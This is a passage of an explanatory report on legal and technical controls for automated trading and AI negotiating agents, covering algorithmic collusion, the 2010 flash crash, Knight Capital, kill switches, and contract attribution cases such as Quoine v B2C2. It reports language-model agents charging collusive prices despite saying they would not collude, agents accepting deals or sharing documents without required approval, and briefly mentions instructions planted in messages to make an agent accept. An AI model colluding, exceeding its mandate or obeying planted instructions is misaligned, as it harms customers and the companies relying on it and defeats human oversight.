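US and EU law both prohibit competitors from agreeing on prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, and price-fixing can lead to prison. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty covers agreements and also "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. Human managers who accepted the $2.15 floor by email would have faced serious legal risk, even if they had sold at $2.14 the next day. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm much as it is for an employee.

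A company may legally watch a competitor's price and independently choose the same one. To find such parallel pricing illegal, US courts require further evidence of an agreement, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that parallel conduct proves coordination only when there is no other plausible explanation. The agents in Fish and colleagues' market were not told to collude and exchanged no messages. Companies using them would therefore probably avoid liability under US and EU competition law, although customers would pay nearly as much as under a cartel.

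Not knowing how an agent works is a poor defence. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior US antitrust official, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." They also show that asking a model whether it would help with collusion is an inadequate check. GPT-4 told a user that it would not, but agents built on it charged collusive prices.

Most of the recent cases involve shared software. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords, partly because the software used the landlords' private data. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would stop the software from using rivals' current private data to recommend rents and allow it to be trained only on data at least a year old. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had all licensed the same pricing software.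 The customers did not allege that the software passed confidential data between the hotels, and buying from the same vendor was not enough by itself to support the claim. A California law in force since January 2026 goes further. It specifically covers shared pricing algorithms used as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it forbids coercing others to adopt the recommended price.

In the closest EU precedent, the operator of an online booking system sent the Lithuanian travel agencies that used it a message announcing a cap on discounts. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that agencies aware of the message could be presumed to have joined the scheme unless they distanced themselves from it, reported it or produced other evidence against the presumption. Proof that the message had been sent was not enough on its own. The judges had human readers in mind, so if a competitor's proposal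 reaches only a company's negotiating agent, someone will have to decide whether the company was aware of it.

A company can break manipulation law without any agreement with a competitor. US law forbids manipulating commodity prices and knowingly sending false reports that could affect them. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits manipulating benchmarks, including by supplying false or misleading information for them. Separate EU rules cover wholesale electricity and gas. Since January 2026, the EU has exempted many smaller benchmarks from its rules on how publishers produce them, but it still regulates certain commodity benchmarks.

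Intent is hard to prove when an agent makes the trade. US authorities must prove that a defendant meant to create a false price or, under a newer rule against deceptive schemes, at least acted recklessly. A company that discovered the $430 purchase afterwards could claim that its agent had simply made a bad deal. That claim would be harder to make if the company's records showed the agent overpaying every week, and only in the deals that the agency counted.

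## What happened when trading machines failed at speed, and what rules followed?

Collusion and stale reference prices cost buyers money over weeks or months, but on financial exchanges, trading programs far simpler than a language model have done serious damage in minutes. US regulators investigated two of these failures in detail, one from 2010 and one from 2012. Several controls that companies now want for negotiating agents come from the rules for trading programs, including the kill switch, which stops an automated system from trading and cancels its open offers.

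### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indexes fell 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets.

To protect the shares it held against a fall in the market, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, for about $4.1 billion. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprints the report's summary and part of a New York Times article, identifies the company as Waddell & Reed. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, with no minimum price and no minimum time in which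 to finish. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using a mixture of manual orders and programs that took account of price.

High trading volume usually suggests that there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it didn't. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and then began to sell them, often to one another. Shortly after 2:45 p.m. they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, yet ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. Under the 9% rule, those trades alone justified selling another

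27,000 × 0.09 = 2,430 contracts

at a moment when hardly anyone wanted to keep the ones they had. The price fell 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Some of the selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price soon began to rise. Nobody switched off the fund's program, which kept selling until about 2:51 as the market recovered.

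The pause did not cover shares. Many firms' systems had stopped trading shares when prices moved too far, and a significant number of firms withdrew altogether. This was prudent for each firm, but it left sellers with almost no buyers. Some orders to sell at any price were matched with stub quotes, placeholder offers that dealers post far from the market price because they are obliged to quote something. Shares traded for as little as a cent and as much as $100,000. More than two minutes after the futures had started to recover, shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell to one cent, according to CME Group, which owns the futures exchange. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in them, but orders went to other exchanges. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

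A limit on the program's speed would have taken effect first. Selling 75,000 contracts evenly over five hours would have meant selling 250 a minute, or about 3,250 by 2:45, but the program had sold about 35,000 by then. A price limit would have stopped it a little later. The E-Mini fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:45, so an instruction to stop after a 2% fall would have halted the program within those four minutes.

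Either limit might have prevented the crash. Among investors other than the short-term traders, sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, while buyers bought about 50,000. Without the fund's 35,000, the sellers would have sold about 45,000, less than the buyers bought. But some of those buyers may have bought only because the price had fallen. The report also predates the case against Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader. US authorities charged him in 2015 with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

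### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a mistake in installing software cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software but did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it wrote new code to replace Power Peg, reusing the setting that had once switched the old feature on. A technician copied the new code to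 only seven of the eight servers.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing staff the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

The eighth server then received 212 customer orders. It sent out smaller orders to fill each one, but because the counter was gone, it kept sending them after the customer's order was complete. In about 45 minutes, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for each minute of trading.

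Knight's staff tried to fix the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

The SEC identified several missing controls, and they would have acted at very different times.

| Missing control | When it would have acted |
|---|---|
| A second technician checks every server | Before 1 August |
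| Someone reads and acts on the error emails | Between 8:01 and 9:30, before any loss |
| The router compares shares traded with shares ordered | When the first customer order was complete |
| The router stops when an account exceeds its limit | Within seconds |
| Staff have instructions for when to disconnect the router | After people noticed the problem and reacted |

The fourth row refers to an account in which the unwanted shares piled up. It had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, so the account would have reached the limit in about a second. Enforcing a limit that low might have interrupted legitimate business, since other trades passed through the same account. But even an enforced limit of $200 million would have stopped the router in less than two minutes.

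If someone had disconnected the router after five minutes, Knight would still have lost about $50 million at the average rate. A kill switch that depends on a person is therefore a poor substitute for an automatic limit. Knight's monitoring screen showed positions but not the limits, so whoever was watching had to know the limits already. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight had a price control that kept orders within 9.5% of the best available price, but it did not apply to the 212 orders because Knight had received them before the market opened. It would also have missed most of the problem, since the individual prices were often reasonable and the main error was the number of trades. A price ceiling on the 10-gigabit link would likewise miss duplicate orders, but a running total like the one Janz and colleagues propose would catch them.

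### The market access rule

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. The SEC had proposed Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, before the flash crash and adopted it afterwards in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule makes brokers responsible for every order that reaches an exchange through them, including orders from their customers' computers.

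Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject any order that would put a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also be designed to reject orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates. Only people and accounts the broker has approved may use its systems, and its surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

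The broker must also have direct and exclusive control of the financial controls. It cannot accept a customer's assurance that the customer's software has already checked each order. This gives the trader a more independent check than BNY's system gave Microsoft, because a broker handling a customer's order usually just wants to avoid being left with a debt the customer can't pay.

The rule did not prevent Knight's loss because the firm's compliance staff had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, another Knight system had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could fail in a similar way. The annual certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, and the chief executive signed it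 in March 2012 without noticing the error. The SEC's $12 million penalty was small compared with the trading loss, and the loss was presumably the stronger lesson for other brokers.

### Futures exchanges and the CFTC

The CFTC took a different approach in its *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), which require a futures exchange to have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. The exchange must also apply risk controls to every electronic order before it can trade, and promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption. Berkovitz (2020) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* that the requirements apply directly to exchanges and only indirectly to the people who trade there.

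The principles cover orders typed by a person as well as orders from a program, so an exchange does not have to establish whether an AI agent sent a particular order. The exchange chooses the controls, and the CFTC mentions several that exchanges already used, including kill switches, checks for typing errors and price collars. A price collar rejects orders too far from a reference price. With a reference price of $400 a tonne for fertiliser and a 5% collar, the exchange would reject a bid above $420. A dynamic collar moves with the market to avoid blocking sensible orders after prices change, but it can follow a crash downwards if it moves too quickly.

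Several groups objected to leaving so much to the exchanges. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the principles imprecise and unenforceable. Critics also pointed out that exchanges earn fees from their customers' trading, which can conflict with their duty to police those customers. The CFTC replied that exchanges understand their own systems best and want to keep their markets reliable. It also cited a 2019 case in which it had punished a clearing house for breaking similarly broad principles. That case shows that the CFTC can enforce such principles, but not that they would prevent another accident, and even a more detailed rule had not prevented Knight's.

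### Testing and kill switches in Europe

In the European Union, the duty falls on the trading firm as well as the exchange. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm and is more detailed than either US rule.

The UK kept a version of the regulation after leaving the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017) includes a requirement that firms have a clear method for developing and testing an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. This requirement is harder to apply to a language model that a firm rents over the internet. The developer may change the model while the firm's own software stays the same, and the firm may not know whether the change is substantial. A test may also miss a mistake that the model makes only rarely.

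Once the algorithm is running, the firm must limit the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends. It must also monitor trading in real time, and its systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Knight's emails also arrived in real time, but Knight had not told anyone to respond to them.

The regulation also requires each firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. The firm has to know which algorithm, trader or customer is responsible for each order. Otherwise, one faulty program could force it to cancel everything. The rules for trading venues reproduced by Better Regulation, a legal information service, require exchanges to be able to suspend a member and cancel its orders too, for instance at the member's request.

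The switch cancels only unexecuted orders, so it would have stopped Knight's router from making more trades but would not have reversed those it had already made. Similarly, a company can use a kill switch to withdraw its agent's open offer for the link, but not to undo a contract the agent has already accepted.

Energy has separate rules. In 2024 the EU added a provision on algorithmic trading to REMIT, its wholesale energy regulation. A company that trades electricity or gas this way must have resilient and fully tested systems, limits on its trading, and controls that prevent erroneous orders. It must also tell its national energy regulator and ACER, the EU energy regulators' agency, that it uses algorithms. Of the rules described here, this provision comes closest to covering a company that uses software to buy a physical commodity.

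### Pausing a whole market

A firm's kill switch removes only that firm from the market, while a market-wide pause stops all trading and gives buyers time to return. In the flash crash of May 2010, prices did not fall far enough to trigger a market-wide pause. The SEC's chair told Congress that within weeks the agency was working with exchanges on pauses for individual stocks as well.

The current US rules cover both individual stocks and the whole market. Each stock may trade only within a band around its recent average price, and trading in it pauses for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. All US share trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall stops trading for the day. The 7% threshold triggered pauses on four days in March 2020, during the first weeks of the Covid-19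 pandemic.

These pauses work only if the exchanges coordinate. Accenture's shares kept falling in 2010 partly because orders could move to an exchange that had not slowed down. A pause by one of four network operators would have the same weakness, because a faulty purchasing agent could keep buying from the other three.

### What supervisors have said about AI

Recent official statements have mostly warned about AI in trading without creating separate rules for it. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the UK financial system, warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and all sell at once in a crisis. It also suggested that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The flash crash gives some support to the first concern, since many firms' systems reacted to falling prices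 in similar ways, but the second remains hypothetical.

The risks that FINRA, which oversees US brokers under the SEC's supervision, listed in its 2026 oversight report include agents that act without human approval, exceed the authority their users intended, or reach decisions in so many steps that nobody can trace them. FINRA holds that its existing rules apply whatever technology a broker uses. A broker whose language model sent Knight's 4 million orders would therefore be as responsible for them as Knight was.

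### How far the comparison holds

A single negotiation is far slower than the trading on 6 May 2010. If each round takes a minute, a ten-round negotiation over a network link leaves time for somebody to step in. The parties also have less opportunity to set off a chain reaction, because a company that buys a link to connect its data centres won't resell it a second later.

A company that runs many slow negotiations at once can still commit a lot of money quickly. Suppose its agent is bargaining over 500 links, each with an $8,000 ceiling, and a faulty update makes it accept every offer. The agent could commit the company to as much as $4 million within a minute, even though each negotiation looks slow and each price is allowed. Slowness also gives no protection if nobody is watching, as happened at Knight, which had 89 minutes of warnings before it lost any money.

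Agents that respond to one another's purchases could also set off a chain reaction. If an operator raises its prices as a route fills up, some buyers' agents may treat the increase as a sign of shortage and reserve capacity early, which would fill the route further and raise the price again. The fund's program made a similar mistake when it treated other traders' volume as demand. Nobody seems to have seen such a chain reaction with bandwidth, and an operator could prevent one by limiting how much each customer may reserve in advance.

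A more serious difference is that negotiated deals are expressed in words. On an exchange, a computer can check an order by comparing a few numbers with their limits. Even if the link had a reference price, a price collar based on it would pass the $6,500 contract that renews for a year. Knight's software could count shares exactly, but a purchasing system may have to decide whether a sentence in a message is an order.

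Companies whose agents negotiate by message also have no exchange to cancel a mistaken deal. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, the UK version of the EU's rules for trading venues, requires each venue to have a policy on cancelling orders and completed trades. The US exchanges could cancel the one-cent trades in 2010 because all their traders had accepted rules that allowed it. Two companies that negotiate by message have no such rules unless they first write them into a contract. Without such rules, a buyer whose agent agrees to pay $85,000 instead of $8,500 has to ask the operator to release it from the deal or go to court.

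### Which deals the rules reach

Most purchases of physical goods and network capacity fall outside all of these rules.

| Deal | Rule on automated trading that applies |
|---|---|
| Shares bought on a US exchange through a broker | Market access rule |
| Wheat futures on a US exchange | CFTC's principles, through the exchange |
| Commodity futures that an investment firm's algorithm trades on an EU exchange | Regulation 2017/589 |
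| Gas for delivery in the EU, traded by algorithm on an energy exchange | REMIT |
| The same gas, negotiated directly by two companies' agents | Possibly REMIT |
| Microsoft's Treasury bill, negotiated directly with BNY | Apparently none |
| PhosAgro's reagent | None |
| The 10-gigabit link | None |

The Treasury bill is a security, but the market access rule covers only trading on an exchange or a similar electronic venue. BNY still has to satisfy its banking supervisors, so the trade was subject to some regulation. Similarly, the ban on manipulating commodity prices can apply to a private sale of fertiliser, even though no rule requires the seller's agent to have a kill switch.

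EU law lists telecommunications bandwidth among the things on which a derivative can count as a financial instrument. If an investment firm's algorithm traded cash-settled contracts on bandwidth prices, it could therefore come under Regulation 2017/589. The regulation does not apply to a company that rents a link to send data over it.

Under REMIT, two purchasing agents in the same factory could likewise face different rules. REMIT covers private contracts as well as exchange trades, but its provision on algorithms applies to orders, and it is unclear whether an offer in a conversation between two agents counts as an order. It covers supplies for a customer's own use only if the customer can consume more than 600 gigawatt-hours a year. Large fertiliser plants that make ammonia easily exceed this because natural gas is their main raw material. Such a plant in the EU might therefore have to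 test, limit and declare the agent that buys its gas, while the agent that buys its reagents could run with only the controls the company chose to add.

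## Who is bound when an agent agrees to a bad deal?

Under contract law, most of which is older than language models, a company usually has to honour a bad price that its agent accepts in a private negotiation. The main exceptions are for mistakes that the other side knew about or should have noticed, and judges have disagreed about how to apply these exceptions when both sides use software.

### A tool, not a legal agent

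In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another and owes it duties such as loyalty. A program cannot owe duties, own property or pay damages. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, therefore treats programs as instruments of whoever uses them. When a company's AI agent sends an offer, the company is making that offer, just as if it had sent a printed letter.

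Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. The claim was small and the ruling doesn't bind other courts, but nobody seems to have persuaded a court to accept the airline's argument.

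The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which every state except New York has adopted, leads to the same result. Under section 14, two companies' programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. According to the drafters' commentary, the necessary intention comes from the companies' decision to program and use the machines.

Section 10 covers errors but gives the owner of a negotiating agent little protection. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's program can undo it if the program gave no chance to correct it. The individual must also report the mistake promptly, try to return anything received, and not have benefited. A salesperson at a small carrier who types $800 instead of $8,000 might qualify, but a program that made the same mistake would not, because it is not an individual.

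Section 10 also covers parties that agree on a procedure for detecting errors in the messages between them. If one party follows the procedure and the other does not, and the second would have caught the error by following it, the first can avoid the effect of the faulty message. The ordinary law of mistake and the contract's terms govern other errors.

### The UN's model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model statutes that countries can copy into their own law. It adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and later published the text with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed what the software did. Under Article 10, a company cannot excuse a breach of the law solely by pointing to its use of software.

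Article 7 sets out how to attribute an agent's action. The parties can agree on a procedure, such as counting a message as the buyer's only if it carries the buyer's digital signature. Otherwise, the action is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose. Relevant evidence includes who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the currency test described earlier, Kinexys built Hyundai Card's agent, but Hyundai Card set its permissions and would have received the euros, so the purchase would probably count as Hyundai Card's.

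A company cannot disown an action under Article 7 merely because it was unexpected. It may still have a way out under Article 8, which prevents the counterparty from relying on the action if both of these conditions hold:

- the company using the system could not reasonably have expected the action
- the counterparty knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it

Article 8 is optional because some drafters thought it unnecessary or worried that it would interfere with national rules on mistake. According to UNCITRAL, the drafters had in mind outcomes that would have led the company to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms had it foreseen them.

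Published tests could make the first condition harder to meet. In Liu's simulations, every model sometimes accepted an offer or shared a document without the required approval. A company that deploys such a model after seeing those results will struggle to argue that it could not have expected a breach.

No country appears to have enacted the Model Law yet. UNCITRAL (2026), in its overview of 1 September, lists which countries have adopted its other model laws but has no column for this one. The missing column is weaker evidence than an empty one would be, because a country could have copied some of the articles without UNCITRAL recording it.

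The *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, which the Parliament of Mauritius passed in May, recognises contracts between automated systems and lets people withdraw typing errors in some circumstances. But it follows the wording of an older UN convention and adds no rule on attribution or unexpected actions.

| Text | Status | Can software form a contract without human review? | Special rule for unexpected actions by software? |
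|---|---|---|---|
| US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999) | Law in 49 states | Yes | No |
| UN Electronic Communications Convention (2005) | In force in 18 countries by mid-2024 | Yes | No |
| UNCITRAL Model Law (2024) | Template with no recorded enactment | Yes | Optional |
| Mauritius's amendment (2026) | Passed, but starts only on a date fixed by proclamation | Yes | No |

Countries may adopt the Model Law as part of a larger package. In 2025, the Commonwealth Secretariat published a model law on digital trade that, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal, directly incorporates UNCITRAL's model laws on electronic commerce. In a note dated 15 May, UNCITRAL (2026) outlines how it could merge its six electronic-commerce texts into one.

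For now, companies in different countries may start from different rules. Russia has joined the 2005 convention. India has not, but its Information Technology Act of 2000 treats a message from a system that a company has programmed to run automatically as the company's own. In a dispute between PhosAgro and Pharcos, either rule would probably bind the companies behind the agents, but neither would settle what happens if one agent has made an obvious mistake.

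### Ether at 250 times the market rate

The leading case on such mistakes is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that its co-founder Maxime Boonen had written. If the program found too few orders on the exchange to calculate a price, it used fixed "deep prices", including an offer to sell one ether for 10 bitcoin. Quimbee's *B2C2 Ltd. v. Quoine Pte. Ltd*, a study aid for law students, explains that Boonen wanted these prices to protect B2C2 in uncertain markets and make any trade at them worth the risk.

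Quoine also had a program that posted orders based on prices at other exchanges. In April 2017, an oversight in updating Quoine's systems stopped that program, and most of the orders disappeared. B2C2's program then offered ether at about 10 bitcoin, as programmed, when the market rate was about 0.04. Quoine's software calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough security for their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's.

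B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate it would have received

309 × 0.04 ≈ 12 bitcoin

Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued, because under Quoine's terms a completed order was irreversible. Quoine replied that the two customers had bought by mistake, so the contracts had never been valid.

Under Singapore law, one side's mistake makes a contract void only if it concerns a fundamental term and the other side knew about it. The trial judge accepted that the customers honestly believed the platform would have safeguards against such trades, and that this belief was fundamental to the contracts, as the law firm Kingsley Napley explains. But four of the five appeal judges held that the customers had made an assumption about how the platform would work, not a mistake about a term of the contracts, such as the price or the amount.

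The majority also rejected the defence on the question of knowledge. Neither program had any knowledge, and no person at B2C2 had watched the trades. B2C2's program could only follow Boonen's instructions, so the judges examined what he had known. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the 10-bitcoin offer, and whether he had acted to exploit such a mistake. The trial judge had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. The appeal court also considered anything he learned before the contracts were formed, as WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* points out. This did not change the outcome, because Boonen had not foreseen the failure and learned of the trades only after they were complete.

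The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. In his view, a reasonable trader who saw them would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong, and a human trader who realised this could not have kept the profit. Mance saw no good reason for B2C2 to keep it merely because nobody had been watching the trades.

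Both views have some merit. The majority's approach makes trades more certain, and it held Quoine to its own terms after an accident that Quoine had caused. Mance's test is easy to apply when the price is 250 times the market rate but much harder at 1.3 times, where a trader who regretted a purchase might claim that the price had obviously been an error. However, his approach prevents a company from gaining an advantage by leaving its software unattended. It also resembles the optional Article 8, which covers what the counterparty should have known.

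### Offers that nobody wrote

If the buyer of the 10-gigabit link uses a language model, the majority's question about the programmer's knowledge has no obvious person to apply to. Boonen typed the number 10 into his program, but nobody types the $7,400 offer in round six. The model's developer has never heard of the link, and the employee who wrote the prompt may have written only "get the lowest price you can".

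The court did not claim to have answered this question. The majority relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same output. The trial judge in the earlier Singapore International Commercial Court decision, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), had left open how the law should treat artificial intelligence that might be said to have a mind of its own.

The employee who wrote the prompt is the nearest equivalent to Boonen. If the prompt tells the agent to look for sellers who have misplaced a decimal point and accept before they notice, the company plainly intends to exploit mistakes. Most prompts won't contain such an instruction, and the company would then not know about any particular mistake, however obvious, and could keep the gain.

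That result looks odd when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as many do. Suppose the operator's agent offers the link for $720, and the buyer's agent writes in its private notes, "This is probably a typing error for $7,200. Accept quickly." A human buyer who had that thought could not enforce the contract in Singapore or England. But if no employee reads the agent's notes, the buyer might have no knowledge of the error under the majority's test. A court could treat the notes as the company's own records, but a model's stated reasons are not always the real cause of its output, and a company could stop keeping the notes.

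UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule that would infer a company's state of mind from the design of its system and the circumstances in which the company put it into operation, but they decided to leave the question to judges. An objective test fits language models better, because a judge can ask how a reasonable supplier would have understood a $720 offer without deciding whether any person or machine had thought about it.

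### Three disputes over the link

**The agent goes over its private limit.** The buyer's mandate sets a ceiling of $8,000, but the buyer's agent accepts $8,500 without asking anyone. The buyer will almost certainly have to pay, because the price was ordinary, the agent appeared to have authority to accept it, and the operator had no way of knowing about the ceiling.

The law has long treated human employees in much the same way. If a company makes someone its purchasing manager, suppliers may assume that person has the job's usual powers, unless they know or have reason to suspect otherwise. Lawyers call this apparent authority. The company can discipline a manager who breaks a secret limit, but it usually has to honour the contract. A supplier cannot look up another company's internal rules before each sale, while the company can easily disclose or enforce a limit. Because software is not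 a legal agent, a court would probably reach this result by asking how the operator could reasonably have understood the messages.

Article 8 would not help the buyer either. The operator had no reason to suspect a problem. The buyer was willing to pay up to $9,000 if necessary, so it can hardly claim that it would have refused the contract at $8,500.

The answer could change if the operator had seen the limit. Under the proposal from Janz and colleagues, the operator would check the agent's signed wallet before quoting, so it could not reasonably rely on an $8,500 acceptance if the wallet showed an $8,000 limit. A remark during the talks is weaker evidence. An agent that writes "I can't go above $8,000" may be revealing its mandate, but negotiators often say this as a bluff.

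Disclosing the limit therefore protects the buyer in court but weakens it in the negotiation. As a compromise, the buyer could tell every operator that its agent cannot agree to automatic renewal, and that any price above $10,000 needs a signed confirmation from a named employee. Since $10,000 is more than the buyer would ever pay, the operator learns almost nothing about its actual $9,000 limit. The buyer could also state that every deal is provisional until an employee approves it, which would usually prevent a binding contract from forming before then.

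**The counterparty knows about an obvious price error.** If the operator asks $8,500, the buyer's agent agrees to pay $85,000, and a salesperson at the operator reads the reply, the buyer has a strong defence. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, an English case from 1939, a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound after discussing prices per piece. A pound contained about three skins, so the quote was roughly a third of what the seller meant. The court refused to enforce the quote because the buyer must have realised it was a mistake.

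If the operator's side is also software, the buyer's position depends on which test the court applies. Under Article 8 or Mance's approach, the operator should have known that nobody offers ten times the asking price. Under the majority's approach, the buyer would have to find a person at the operator who knew. A court following the majority might also object that the buyer's employees never misunderstood the price and only assumed that their software would stay within its ceiling, much as Quoine's customers assumed that the platform would protect them. The buyer's best reply is that the messages show the error, since its agent was answering an offer of $8,500.

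An operator that causes the mistake is in a worse position. If it lied about the link, or planted instructions in its messages to make the agent accept, the buyer could usually cancel the contract for misrepresentation. The operator could hardly claim under Article 8 that it didn't know the buyer would be surprised.

**The two agents record different terms.** The operator's agent sends two offers a second apart, one at $7,200 with 99.9% availability and the other at $7,700 with 99.99%. The buyer's agent replies, "Agreed." The buyer's system records the second offer, and the operator's system records the first.

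Neither record settles the matter. A court would read the messages and ask what a reasonable person would have understood by them. It might decide that "Agreed" refers to the most recent offer, in which case the operator owes 99.99% whatever its database contains. If the messages fit both readings equally well, and neither side had reason to know of the other's reading, there may be no contract. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus*, an English case from 1864, the parties agreed on the sale of cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships had that name, one sailing in October and the other in December, and each side claimed to have meant a different one. The seller could not make the buyer take the cotton.

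Finding that there was no contract would be awkward if the link had already carried data for two weeks. A court would probably infer some agreement from the parties' conduct, or order the buyer to pay a reasonable sum for what it had used. The companies can avoid most such disputes by requiring each acceptance to name one numbered offer, as in Albayaydh and Zhao's message format, and by having both systems confirm the same terms, as BNY's protocol did. They could also agree beforehand whose record counts if their records still differ.

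### Recovering the loss from a supplier

A buyer that has to pay the operator may still have a claim against whoever supplied its agent. Several suppliers are often involved, including the developer of the language model, the integrator that turned it into a purchasing agent, and the platform that carried the messages. The Model Law does not cover these claims, so they depend mainly on each supplier's contract with the buyer.

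Those contracts usually favour the supplier. Standard terms for business software often exclude lost profits and cap the supplier's total liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose the buyer pays $300 a month for its agent, which then commits it to the unwanted one-year renewal at $78,000. The cap would be

12 × $300 = $3,600

or less than 5% of the bill. Terms for language models commonly warn that outputs may be wrong and make the customer responsible for checking them. Suppliers often promise to defend customers against copyright claims, but that promise does not cover a bad bargain.

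English courts can strike down an unreasonable limit on liability in a supplier's standard terms, but they are reluctant to do so for an experienced company that could have negotiated the contract. Avoiding the limit by suing for negligence is also difficult, because courts in many common-law countries restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss.

The buyer also has to show that something went wrong. If an integrator promised a hard check at $8,000 and forgot to switch it on, that is an ordinary breach of contract. It is harder to sue over a model that misreads one renewal clause in fifty, since it may be working as its developer described. A buyer with enough bargaining power could ask the integrator to pay for any purchase that exceeds the written mandate, whatever the cause. The integrator can control that risk by adding a hard check, while the developer of a general-purpose model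 does not know what the mandate says.

Platforms can also be liable. Quoine lost because it reversed completed trades without a contractual right to do so. UNCITRAL designed Article 8 to preserve platform rules that allow such reversals.

Recent legislation has done little to change this for companies. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product from December 2026, but it compensates only individuals and does not cover purely financial losses such as an overpriced contract. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Since January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, and the law does not abolish contractual caps on liability.

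A pending US hiring case, *Mobley v. Workday*, could widen suppliers' responsibility. Job applicants claim that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. In 2024 a federal judge allowed them to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she let the age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of a much larger group. The alleged agent is the company, not its software, and the ruling is based on anti-discrimination statutes, so it would not directly help a buyer that overpaid for a network link. No court seems to have decided a dispute over a contract negotiated by two language models.

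### Proposals for new rules

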